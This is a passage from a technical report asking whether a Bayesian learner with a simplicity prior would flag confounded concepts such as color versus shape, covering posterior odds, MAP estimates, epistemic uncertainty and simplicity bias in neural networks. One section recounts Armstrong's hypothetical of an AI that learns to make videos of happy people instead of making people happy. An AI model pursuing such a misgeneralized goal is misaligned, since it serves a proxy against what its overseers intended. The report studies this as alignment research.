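# Would exact Bayesian inference with a simplicity-favoring prior flag an ambiguous concept?

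## What is concept ambiguity, and what would it mean to flag it?

In machine learning, a concept is ambiguous when the labeled examples fit two or more rules equally well and those rules give different answers on some new case. For example, a program might be trained only on red circles labeled "yes" and blue squares labeled "no". When it is then shown a red square, the right answer is "yes" if the labels depend on color and "no" if they depend on shape. The training examples can't show which rule is right, because color and shape always varied together in them.

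A concept here is a rule for labeling inputs, such as "yes to red things" or "yes to circles". Two concepts are confounded when they give the same label to every training example. A conflict input is one that confounded concepts label differently, such as the red square, which is a yes by color and a no by shape. A conflict input can look ordinary. The training examples include many red things and many squares, and only the combination is new. An enormous red circle might look much stranger, but it is not a conflict input, because both concepts label it yes.

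Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, treat a concept as a function from inputs to labels. They compare a source, whose inputs are labeled, to a target, whose inputs are not. On the source, all the candidate concepts correlate perfectly with one another and with the labels, but on the target they sometimes disagree. Daniels and colleagues call this a complete spurious correlation and describe the correct generalization as "fundamentally underspecified". Most earlier work dealt with incomplete correlations, where the training set contains a few labeled exceptions (a handful of red squares, say) that a method can weight more heavily. With a complete correlation, the training set has no such exceptions. A better fit doesn't help either, because some classifiers with zero error still rely on the unintended attribute, as *Diversify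 and Disambiguate* (2022) points out.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a test very close to the red-square test. They trained three kinds of neural network on images in which color, shape, scale and orientation always varied together, then tested the networks on mismatched combinations. All three kinds labeled the mismatched images overwhelmingly by color. Accuracy measures only which label a network picked, so the result shows that the networks preferred color but not how confident they were. The paper also includes a small proof that the weight settings that label every image by color do not overlap with those that label every image by shape, although both groups lie inside the larger set that fits the training data. For a network, then, a concept is best understood as the set of functions that follow the rule on the inputs of interest.

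### Prior, likelihood, posterior

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every hypothesis, rather than picking one, and revises those probabilities as examples arrive. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before any examples. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed labels. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses sum to one.

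Suppose the learner considers only the color rule and the shape rule. Both rules predict every training label with certainty, so their likelihoods are equal, and the posterior odds between them are the same as the prior odds.

One common kind of prior favors rules with a short description length, which is the number of binary digits (bits) in the shortest statement of the rule in some fixed language. Each extra bit halves the prior probability. Suppose the shape rule takes 5 bits more than the color rule, a difference called the complexity gap. The prior favors color by 2⁵, or 32, to 1, and after any number of red circles and blue squares the posterior is still about 97% for color and 3% for shape. (This calculation and the others with colored shapes below are original to this report and use invented numbers.) The gap depends on the language. If the language had a short word for "circle"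 but could only describe "red" by its wavelengths, the prior would favor shape instead.

It is hard to generalize from examples without some preference of this kind. The rule "yes to red things until next Tuesday, and to blue things from then on" also fits every example. A learner that gave this rule and "yes to red things" equal weight could predict nothing about next Wednesday.

To label the red square, the learner averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each hypothesis by its posterior probability. This model average gives "yes" a probability of 97%. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes the same procedure for neural networks, where each setting of the weights is a hypothesis, and contrasts it with ordinary training, which returns a single setting.

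The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate keeps only the most probable hypothesis. In the two-rule example, it keeps the color rule and answers yes with probability 100%, so the 3% disappears. In a neural network, the MAP estimate is the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. But a huge number of weight settings implement the color rule, and the rule's posterior probability is the total over all of them. The setting with the highest density could therefore belong to a concept whose total probability is small.

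### Three criteria for flagging

Whether 3% counts as a flag depends on what flagging means. People who ask whether a learner "notices" an ambiguity can mean at least three different things.

Under the label criterion, the learner flags the red square if its predicted label is uncertain. With a rule that flags any case where the model average gives the most likely label a probability below 90%, the learner would not flag the square, because that probability is 97%. The prediction's entropy is about 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fifty-fifty prediction and 0 for a certain one.

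Uncertainty about the label can also come from noise. If careless annotators had flipped one label in five at random, a learner certain of the color rule would still expect them to label the red square "yes" only 80% of the time, and the alarm would sound even though no rival concept was in play. A flag for ambiguity should therefore track epistemic uncertainty, defined as the mutual information between the unknown concept and the label. This is how much the uncertainty about the label would shrink, on average, if the learner were told which concept was right. Without noise, as in the running example, all 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the label are epistemic.

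Under the **rival criterion**, the learner flags the red square if a concept that gives it the other label has at least a set share of the posterior. If that share is 1%, the shape rule easily exceeds it, so the learner flags the square, even though the same posterior did not meet the label criterion.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the color rule has 60% of the posterior, and the other 40% is split evenly among fifty slightly different versions of the shape rule, at 0.8% each. One version might count corners, for example, while another measures the curvature of the outline. The model average is 60 to 40, which meets the label criterion, but no single rival reaches 1%. Grouping the fifty versions into one concept wherever they agree on the inputs of interest fixes this. Anyone reporting a rival's share therefore has to say how finely they divided the rivals.

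Under the **asking criterion**, the learner flags the red square if it decides to ask for the label. That decision depends on the posterior and on how much worse a wrong label is than asking. A 3% chance of error justifies asking if a wrong label is a hundred times as bad as asking, but not if it is ten times as bad.

A learner can also fail to ask because it measures its own uncertainty badly. In active learning, a program chooses which inputs a person should label next, usually the ones it is least sure about. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, describe how this can fail when two features are correlated. In their motivating example, a classifier learns from photographs of land birds mostly on land and water birds mostly on water. It may come to rely on the background, so that it is confident about a water bird standing on land and never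 requests the label that would correct it. In a toy version with two numerical features, they measured uncertainty by distance from the classifier's boundary. The correlation tilted the boundary and left large regions where the classifier was confidently wrong, while the queries went to points it already labeled correctly. They illustrate the same failure with Bayesian logistic regression, a simple linear model that averages over its parameters, so averaging alone does not always prevent it. Still, the correlation in their examples is strong but not complete, and a linear model is very different from a neural network.

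The score used by Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues shows how far the criteria for flagging ambiguity can diverge. It is the average entropy of the sampled models' individual predictions. If the posterior is split evenly between the color rule and the shape rule, each rule gives its own label for the red square probability 1, so every entropy is zero and the average is zero. A learner that asked only when this score was high would never ask about the red square, even though the two rules, and therefore the two labels, are equally probable. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues use the score for a different purpose, to rank whole sources of images such as countries or cameras, and real networks are seldom perfectly certain. Still, the example shows that a Bayesian learner will not necessarily ask about an ambiguous concept.

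### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

The question in this form grew out of Stuart Armstrong's work. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Filan, he uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features behind a goal break down in a new setting, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the old concept to that setting. Some concepts can be extended in one clear way, while others can be extended in several. The everyday notion of temperature, for example, became partly a quantity in physics and partly the feeling of being hot or cold.

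Armstrong's central example is an AI system that learns its goal from videos of happy people. Both "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans" fit the training data. A powerful system that settled on the video goal would fill the universe with videos. Armstrong thinks the video goal will always be the best explanation of the data, because the videos are exactly what the training rewarded. He ranks the intended goal below it in "probability, or simplicity, or fit", but far above absurd candidates such as stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proven.

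That phrase mixes three things that Bayesian inference treats separately. The prior reflects simplicity, the likelihood measures fit to the data, and the posterior combines the two into a probability. If the intended goal fits the videos slightly worse (some of the smiling people may be acting), the data count against it, and the case is no longer one of pure confounding. The red square example isolates the harder problem, in which the candidates fit equally well and only the prior can separate them. If Armstrong's ranking is right, the intended concept comes second, as the shape rule does in that example, and the practical issue is whether it has enough probability to be noticed.

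There can also be more candidates than it seems. Armstrong describes a task in which each image shows one handwritten digit above another, with two zeros labeled zero and two ones labeled one. People see two features that fit the labels, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of either zero fits equally well, as do hundreds of other fragments. According to Armstrong, unlabeled images show which of these features occur separately, and so which extrapolations are worth considering.

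Armstrong and his collaborators built methods on that idea. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman re-created an old and probably apocryphal story about a military tank detector. They trained an image classifier on tanks in bright light and empty forests in dim light. It separated the training images perfectly but failed on new ones because it had learned to classify by brightness. Their algorithm produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels, and they report that the two images on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show which feature each used. Their post gives no technical details, but Daniels and colleagues give them for the later ACE method, which trains several classifiers on the same labels and pushes them to disagree confidently on the unlabeled inputs where they already disagree most.

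Methods like these search for the second concept. A Bayesian learner should not have to, since a prior that covers both concepts includes the second one before the learner sees the first red square. Armstrong wants concept extrapolation to be compatible with how a Bayesian agent behaves as it gains information, but he does not claim in the interview that such an agent would flag the ambiguity unprompted.

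### Artifact or correct inference?

There are two ways to explain why a trained network settles on color and applies it with confidence.

One view is that the confidence is an artifact of approximation. Training returns a single setting of the weights, which cannot show where other settings that fit the data equally well would disagree. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that averaging over hypotheses is what distinguishes a Bayesian method, and that averaging matters most when the data leave a network underspecified. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) adds that the settings that fit the data represent many different compelling hypotheses. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) makes the same argument for models of how people choose among options. On this view, an exact model average would show doubt about the red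 square that a single network does not.

The other explanation is that the confidence is correct inference under a simplicity-favoring prior. Scimeca and colleagues found that far more weight settings follow the preferred cue than the neglected one, and they attribute this to the preferred cue's shorter description. If so, a learner that averaged over every setting would mostly be averaging over settings that follow color, and would answer yes with nearly the same confidence as the single network. The complexity penalty that makes the Tuesday rule negligible also lowers the probability of the shape rule, but not as much.

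Both arguments are incomplete. The case for averaging relies on variety among the hypotheses, but that variety only helps if they disagree about the red square. A thousand networks could differ in their weights, and in how they treat purple triangles, and all still output yes for the red square. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* acknowledges that settings which yield similar functions are redundant in the average. The case from abundance needs an estimate of how strongly the posterior favors color over shape. If the odds were ten to one, exact inference would leave the shape rule about 9% of the posterior, which is easily enough to meet the rival criterion. If they were a billion to one, the shape rule's share would be too small for any practical alarm to detect, and the network's confidence would be justified by its prior.

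## What does Bayes' rule do when two concepts fit the data equally well?

Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the two concepts exactly where the prior put them. For two functions f and g and a training set S, the rule takes the form of a product:

P(f | S) / P(g | S) = [P(S | f) / P(S | g)] × [P(f) / P(g)]

The left side is the posterior odds, and the last bracket is the prior odds. The bracket between them compares how well f and g predict the training labels. If f and g give the same label to every training example, that bracket equals 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds regardless of the number of examples.

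*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) applies the same reasoning to all the functions a network can compute. If the network has to fit every training label, a function's likelihood is 1 when it fits them all and 0 otherwise. The posterior is then P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) for every function that fits, where P(S) is the total prior probability of the fitting functions. Bayes' rule therefore rules out the functions that don't fit and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) uses the same formula.

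Random labeling errors do not change this result. Suppose annotators flip one label in ten at random. The color rule and the shape rule each assign probability 0.9 to the labels they match and 0.1 to the labels they miss. They match and miss the same labels, so their likelihood ratio is still 1. The noise only lets rules that miss a few labels keep some probability.

### When the likelihoods do not cancel

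The cancellation assumes that nobody used the concept to choose the inputs. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) studies a game in which players see a few numbers from a hidden set and guess which other numbers belong to it. Its Bayesian model assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the set, so each example favors small sets that contain it over large ones. Suppose the examples are 20, 50 and 80, and the numbers run from 1 to 100. "Multiples of ten" has 10 members and "even numbers" has 50, so each example favors the smaller set by 5 to 1, and all three together favor it by 125 to 1. A teacher who picked the "yes" examples at random from all the circles in a toy box, or from all the red things, would give the learner the same kind of evidence. In ordinary classification, this evidence is missing because the inputs come first and the learner models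 only their labels.

Two hypotheses can also fit equally well on average but have different likelihoods on a particular dataset. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) examines this case because Bayesian methods often give probabilities near 100% to evolutionary trees that can't all be right. In its simplest example, a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% of the time and 60% of the time. Although these are equally wrong, the posterior usually favors one strongly instead of staying near one half. Each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds for the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and the difference between heads and tails tends to grow, in either direction, with more tosses. The posterior lies between 1% and 99% in only about 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, and in less than 1% of datasets with a million.

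Confounded concepts don't produce this swing because their predictions match on every example. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) averages the posterior over many resampled versions of the dataset, which makes extreme probabilities less common when two models fit about equally well. This remedy has no effect on the red circles and blue squares, because every resample gives the same odds as the original dataset.

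Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data can't distinguish its possible values. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) divides the unknowns in such a model into a part that the data inform directly and a part that they don't. The data never change the distribution of the second part given the first. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) adds that we can still learn something about a non-identifiable quantity when the prior ties it to something the data do reveal. Suppose that, under the prior, hurried annotators usually sort by color and careful ones by shape. A training set full of labeling mistakes then raises the probability of the color rule, although no single example separates color from shape. A prior that depends only on the length of a rule has no such links.

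### From functions to labels

A network computes a label for every possible image, and two networks that both follow color may still disagree about purple triangles. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* handles this by defining a function only by its labels on the training images and a chosen set of test images. With 100 test images and two possible labels, 2¹⁰⁰ functions (about 10³⁰) fit the training set perfectly. A concept is a group of these functions, and its posterior probability is the sum of theirs. The probability of "yes" for the red square is likewise a sum:

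P(yes | S) = (total prior probability of the fitting functions that label the red square yes) / P(S)

Different formulas can also express the same function, so the function's probability is the sum of theirs. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) gives a small example in a model of how people learn categories. The model starts from a million random formulas about three yes-or-no features. Three such features allow only eight kinds of object, so many formulas describe the same set of objects. The model merges these duplicates and sets each function's prior to its frequency in the sample. Short formulas come up more often, so the prior favors simple functions. A neural network's prior over functions arises similarly, from random weights instead of random formulas.

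For colored shapes, the full sum is short enough to write out (own derivation). Two colors and two shapes make four kinds of object, and so sixteen possible yes/no functions. The training set fixes the labels of red circles and blue squares, which leaves four functions: "red", "circle", "red and circle", and "red or circle". Of these, "red" and "red or circle" label a red square "yes". Suppose "circle" is 3 bits longer than "red", and each mixed rule is 6 bits longer than "red" because it mentions both features. The prior weights, in the order listed, are in the ratio 64 : 8 : 1 : 1. The probability of "yes" is therefore 65/74, or 87.8%, compared with 88.9% if only "red" and "circle" are considered.

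The mixed rules hardly matter here because there are only two. A hundred separate rules, each 10 bits longer than the color rule and each excluding the red square, would together have 100/1,024 of the color rule's weight, or about 9% of the posterior if no other rules fitted the data. A single such rule would have about 0.1%. The complexity gap between two concepts should therefore be measured from the total probability of each concept's rules, because the lengths of their shortest rules can be misleading.

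The total probability of a group of rules is only reliable if the prior doesn't depend on how the rules are listed. *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (2026) compares two ways of assigning prior probability to hypotheses that constrain a model's parameters. With a complexity-induced prior, the posterior probability of a combined hypothesis is the sum of the posterior probabilities of its parts. The alternative is a uniform prior over a list of hypotheses, which makes the answer depend on how the list is drawn up. A list with one color rule and fifty versions of the shape rule would give shape 50/51 of the probability before the learner saw any data.

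When a concept is loosely worded, so that it covers several specific rules, the likelihood can again favor one concept over another. Suppose the learner gives equal probability to "one of eight colors earns a yes" and "one of two shapes earns a yes". The training set rules out seven of the eight colors and one of the two shapes, so the odds move to 4 to 1 in favor of shape. Each family contains a rule that fits perfectly, but the color family had more of its probability on rules that failed. The odds between the specific rules "red" and "circle" don't change, because both fit the data equally well. Yang and Zhu give a similar case with a fair coin, where one model allows any chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other allows any chance at all. If the two models start with equal probability, the narrower one ends up with 5/6 of the posterior.

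### How fast the rival shrinks

Suppose the color rule and the shape rule are the only candidates, and the color rule is g bits simpler. The shape rule's share of the posterior is then 1/(1 + 2^g). The table lists this share for four values of g, along with the entropy of the predicted label for the red square (own derivation). Both rules are deterministic, so all of that entropy is epistemic uncertainty.

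| Complexity gap (bits) | Posterior odds, color to shape | Shape rule's share | Label entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1/3 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 1/9 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1/1025 | 0.011 |

A one-bit gap in description length barely reduces the entropy, while a ten-bit gap nearly eliminates it. Ten bits is a small difference between two descriptions. Plain computer text usually takes eight bits per letter, so in a description language that used this encoding, one extra letter would divide a rule's prior probability by 256.

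With the thresholds used earlier, the red square meets the label criterion (a top label with probability below 90%) only if the gap is under about 3.2 bits. It meets the rival criterion (a rival with at least 1% of the posterior) if the gap is no more than about 6.6 bits. With a gap of ten bits, asking for the label is worthwhile only if a wrong label is more than 1,025 times as bad as asking.

### Keeping only the winner

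*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) presents two old principles together. Occam's razor is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations, and Epicurus' principle is to keep every hypothesis that fits them. The posterior in the table satisfies both principles, while a MAP estimate satisfies only Occam's razor.

The model average and the MAP estimate differ most when the gap is small. With a gap of a tenth of a bit, the color rule has 51.7% of the posterior and the shape rule 48.3%, so the model average is nearly even and the label entropy is 0.999 bits (own derivation). The MAP estimate is the color rule, which labels the red square yes with probability 100%, as it would if the gap were a hundred bits. At a gap of zero, the MAP prediction is still 100% one way or the other, but something irrelevant has to break the tie, such as the order in which a program lists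 the rules. That confidence is an artifact, because neither the prior nor the data supports it.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) states that MAP inference does not capture epistemic uncertainty. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* describes a prior without averaging as mere regularization, meaning a penalty that steers training away from some solutions. On that view, a network trained with a simplicity penalty has a Bayesian learner's prior but not its averaging, so it prefers the simpler concept without representing how close the decision was.

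The learner loses its doubt by committing to one rule before it considers the red square, not through optimization alone. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2004) study learners that predict a sequence one symbol at a time, using whichever hypothesis best combines prior weight and fit. In the static version, the learner picks one hypothesis and predicts from it, and they regard regularized neural networks as approximations to this. In the dynamic version, the learner finds the best hypothesis for each possible next symbol and compares them. For the red square, it compares the best rule that gives a yes with the best rule that gives a no. If the color rule and the shape rule are the only candidates, and the gap is 3 bits, the odds are 8 to 1, the same as the full average gives.

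The dynamic version still ignores how many rules support each label. If a hundred long rules all labeled the red square "no", the dynamic version would count only the best one, while the model average would count all hundred.

### Young's two-region construction

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, reduces the problem to one hidden bit, J, which a fair coin toss sets to 0 or 1. Inputs come from two regions, 0 and 1. Each label in region 0 is a fresh coin toss, independent of J, while every label in region 1 equals J. All the training data come from region 0, and the learner has to predict a label in region 1.

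The training data have the same distribution whether J is 0 or 1, so they carry no information about J. The label to be predicted is J itself. At every sample size, the mutual information between J and that label is therefore the full entropy of a fair coin toss, which is one bit (log 2 in natural units). None of this uncertainty is noise, because anyone who knew J would know the label. A single observation from region 1 reveals J and removes all the uncertainty.

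In the colored shapes example, J is the choice between the color rule and the shape rule, region 0 contains the red circles and blue squares, and region 1 contains the red squares. The training labels are pure noise in Young's construction and perfectly predictable in the colored shapes example, but the argument applies to both because it requires only a hidden quantity that affects labels outside the training region but not inside it.

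Young also treats a noisy version, in which labels in region 1 differ from J with some fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, the epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats (0.531 bits) for every sample size. One observation from region 1 no longer removes the uncertainty, but ten bring the expected uncertainty below 0.01.

Young's target is a common definition of epistemic uncertainty, which Kendall and Gal worded as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". In the construction, all the uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure, yet no amount of data from the training region explains it away. Young anticipates the reply that practitioners only mean "reducible by some data", and answers that many of their systems still respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the same kind. The proposed fix is a separate category for doubt that only a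 different source of data can remove. (Young also proves that extra data from the training region never reduce this doubt, and that disagreement among separately trained networks does not track it.)

The log 2 comes from the assumption that J is a fair bit. If J is 1 with probability 8/9, the same proof gives 0.503 bits at every sample size, and if the probability is 1,024/1,025, it gives 0.011 bits (own derivation). These match the entropies in the table above because an uneven bit is equivalent to a complexity gap. Young's construction shows that the doubt is permanent without new kinds of data, but its size depends entirely on the prior, and an even prior makes it as large as it can be for two alternatives. The log 2 therefore doesn't establish whether a simplicity-favoring learner would notice the red square.

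One observation removes all the uncertainty only because there are just two possibilities. With the four rules weighted 64 : 8 : 1 : 1, a red square labeled yes rules out "circle" and "red and circle" but leaves "red" ahead of "red or circle" by 64 to 1. Only a blue circle can distinguish those two.

### What "correct under the prior" promises

If 900 labeling problems are drawn from a prior with a 3-bit gap, each with a training set of red circles and blue squares, color is the true rule in about 800 and shape in about 100 (own derivation). A learner that uses the model average always gives "yes" a probability of 8/9 for the red square and is right in about 8/9 of the problems, so it is calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match how often it is right. A learner that uses the MAP estimate states 100% and is right just as often, so it is overconfident even when the prior is exactly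 correct.

Statisticians use this property to test their software. They draw a true value from the prior, simulate data from it, compute the posterior, and check over many repetitions that the true value looks like a random draw from that posterior (*Approximate posterior recalibration*, 2026). Over all the simulated problems, a 90% range has to contain the true value 90% of the time (*Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, 2025).

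The guarantee depends on drawing the problems from the prior. *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) notes that this kind of calibration arises only if the prior matches the process that generates the data. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that it generally holds only on average over the prior, not for any single true value, and that good results on a model's own simulated data don't guarantee sensible results on real data. It mentions a model of air pollution whose prior sometimes generated air denser than a black hole. Even flawless inference from that prior could be calibrated for conditions that don't exist.

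Shape is the true rule in 100 of the 900 problems. The learner is as confident in those 100 as in the rest, and its favored label is wrong in all of them. If the problems come instead from people who care about shape half the time, the learner still gives its favored label a probability of 8/9, but that label is right only half the time. Its average surprise, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, is then 1.67 bits. Giving both labels equal probability would score 1 bit, so here the learner's preference for simplicity makes its predictions worse than having no preference would.

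Poland and Hutter restate a theorem of Solomonoff's that also gives a guarantee for single problems. If the prior includes the true hypothesis, and the learner predicts with the model average and sees each answer afterwards, its total expected squared error can't exceed the natural logarithm of 1 over the true hypothesis's prior probability. Poland and Hutter's bound for learners that rely on the single best hypothesis is exponentially larger. In the example with a 3-bit gap, the shape rule has a prior probability of 1/9, so the limit for the model average is about 2.2. If shape is the true rule, the first red square alone adds about 1.6 to the total error, and the learner makes no more mistakes after seeing that square's label. The theorem therefore guarantees quick recovery once someone labels a conflict input, but it doesn't guarantee caution about the first one.

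Held-out data that resemble the training set contain no red squares, so checks on them won't reveal the problem. Checks on inputs where the concepts disagree may not reveal it either. Young points out that the ideal predictor in the two-region construction passes every calibration test, since its 50% is the true frequency over repeated draws of J. Passing doesn't show that a single label from region 1 would replace the 50% with certainty.

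A probability of 50% can also represent two different states of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out that an even prior can mean either knowing that two possibilities are equally likely or knowing nothing about how likely they are. One alternative it describes is to replace the single prior with a set of priors. If the set runs from a 3-bit preference for color to a 3-bit preference for shape, the probability of "yes" for the red square ranges from 8/9 to 1/9. In many statistical problems, such a range narrows because data bring different priors toward the same conclusion. When the concepts are confounded, the examples don't change the odds under any prior in the set, so the range stays as wide as it was before the first example.

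## How strongly do neural networks favor simple functions before training?

A neural network's output is determined by adjustable numbers called weights, which are set at random before training. Each random setting makes the network compute some function, and some functions come up far more often than others. The network's function prior, P(f), is the probability that a random setting computes the function f. If the training data can't distinguish between two concepts, their posterior odds equal their odds under this prior.

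*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings can lead to the same function, and P(f) is the share of random settings that lead to f. To measure P(f), one draws random weights, runs the network on every possible input and records the labels, then repeats this many times and counts how often each list of labels comes up.

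For a very small network, the probability of each function can be calculated without sampling (own derivation). A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total is above zero. Here the inputs are color (red is 1, blue is 0) and shape (circle is 1, square is 0), and the two weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero. With probability 1/4 both weights are positive, and the perceptron computes "red or circle". It computes "red" if the color weight is positive, the shape weight is negative, and the color weight is larger in magnitude, which has probability 1/8. "Circle" also has probability 1/8. No other function this perceptron can compute answers yes to red circles, and blue squares always get a no because both their inputs are zero. After training on red circles labeled yes and blue squares labeled no, the posterior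 is 1/2 for "red or circle", 1/4 for "red" and 1/4 for "circle", so a red square gets a yes with probability 3/4.

"Red" and "circle" have equal posterior probability because the perceptron treats its two inputs alike. "Red or circle" is more probable than either, even though it takes the most words to state. If blue and square are coded as −1 instead of 0, "red or circle" becomes impossible and the other two rules get half the posterior each. A network's prior depends on how its inputs are coded, much as a description's length depends on the language used.

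### Counting functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran the count on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each, and one output. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a string of 128 labels, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The researchers checked that the network could express almost all of them.

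In samples of between ten million and ten billion draws, Valle Pérez and colleagues saw some functions repeatedly. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be less than 1 in 10¹⁸ (own derivation). When they ranked the functions by frequency, the probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which the tenth item on a list is a tenth as common as the first. The formula they used has no parameters fitted to the data, and it gives the function at rank r a probability of 1/(r × ln 2¹²⁸), or roughly 1/(89r). By that formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, more than 10³⁶ times the uniform value.

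The paper's best-known number, a range of 39 orders of magnitude between the most and least likely functions, comes from extending this curve to all 2¹²⁸ functions. Counting can't measure that range directly, since a sample of ten billion can't show a frequency below one in ten billion. If Zipf's law holds for all the functions, those common enough to be expected at least once in such a sample have only about a fifth of the total probability (own derivation), and the rest belongs to functions that are individually rarer. A function that appears once may be much rarer than its frequency in the sample suggests, so the researchers usually left such functions out of their plots.

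Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether the common functions were also simple by measuring the Lempel-Ziv complexity of each function's string of labels. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string, but no algorithm can compute it for every string. To calculate Lempel-Ziv complexity, they counted the chunks that a compression algorithm needs to build up the string, averaged the counts from a forward and a backward reading, and multiplied the average by log₂ 128, which is 7. A string of 128 identical labels scores 7, and all other scores are multiples of 3.5. In a sample of a hundred million draws, every function with a high probability had a low score.

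A computable stand-in will misjudge the complexity of some strings, such as the digits of π, which a compression algorithm treats as random although a short program generates them. The score also depends on the order in which the 128 inputs are listed, though the researchers report that this hardly matters for simple orderings. They repeated the comparison with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression a standard program could find for the function, and how often the label changes when one bit of the input changes. Probability fell with complexity on these measures too, but some functions were simple on one measure and not on another.

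This objection affects the explanation of the bias more than its measurement. If one function turns up 3,200 times and another 100 times, the prior odds are about 32 to 1 and the complexity gap is about 5 bits, regardless of how well Lempel-Ziv compresses either function. These odds determine whether a learner stays in doubt, and for functions that turn up often enough, counting is enough to estimate them. Nearly every function of a realistic network is too rare to count, so estimating its odds requires a theory of simplicity.

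### The simplicity-bias bound

The theory comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, and it covers many systems besides neural networks. Applied to a network, it gives an upper limit on the function prior:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, and K(f) is the approximate Kolmogorov complexity of f, such as its Lempel-Ziv score. The constants a and b depend on the map and on the complexity measure, but not on f. The slope a is positive and sets how quickly the limit falls as complexity rises. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. The constant b raises or lowers the limit by the same factor for every function, so it does not affect the ratio between two functions' limits. According to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, a little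 sampling is enough to fit both constants, and they can often be predicted without any.

A coding argument shows why such a limit exists (own sketch). Suppose the map from weights to functions has a short description. A program containing that description could compute each function's probability, then assign short codewords to common functions and long ones to rare functions, as Morse code does with letters. A function with probability 1/1,024 would need a codeword of about 10 bits. Its shortest program can't be much longer than this codeword plus the description of the map, so a function that comes up often has to be simple.

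Valle Pérez and colleagues list the conditions under which Dingle and colleagues expect a map to show this bias:

- The map's own description is much shorter than that of a typical output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs, so that outputs can differ in how many inputs lead to them.
- The number of outputs is large.
- The map is nonlinear.
- The map doesn't mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, which a compression algorithm would wrongly score as complex.

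For a neural network, the "inputs" in this list are settings of the weights and the "outputs" are functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks satisfy all five conditions, although they call the last the least understood and support it mainly by observing that no complex function had a high probability. Networks satisfy the first because the description of a network grows slowly as yes-or-no inputs are added, while the description of a typical function doubles in length with each one. With only seven inputs, however, a typical function takes just 128 bits to describe, and a program that builds and runs a network would probably be longer than that in most languages. The theory therefore does not guarantee the good fit found experimentally at this size.

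Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the bound is rigorously proven only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. They add that the bound doesn't explain why networks are biased at all, and shows only that if a map is biased, the bias must favor simple outputs. The bound also depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between architectures.

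The bound is also only an upper limit, so it stops complex functions from being common but allows simple functions to be rare. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats an abundance of simple, improbable outputs as a sign of this kind of bias. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that the further an output falls below the bound, the simpler the inputs that lead to it must be. Most inputs are complex, so outputs far below the bound can have only a limited share of the total probability. The bound therefore estimates the probability of a randomly drawn function well but is unreliable for a function chosen in advance. The color rule and the shape rule are chosen in advance, and either could lie far below its limit, so the bound probably can't distinguish between two simple concepts.

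### What can be proved for a perceptron

Mingard and colleagues proved that one simple network, a perceptron, is biased before training. Its n inputs are each 0 or 1, and its weights are as likely to be positive as negative. The number of possible input combinations that it labels yes is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

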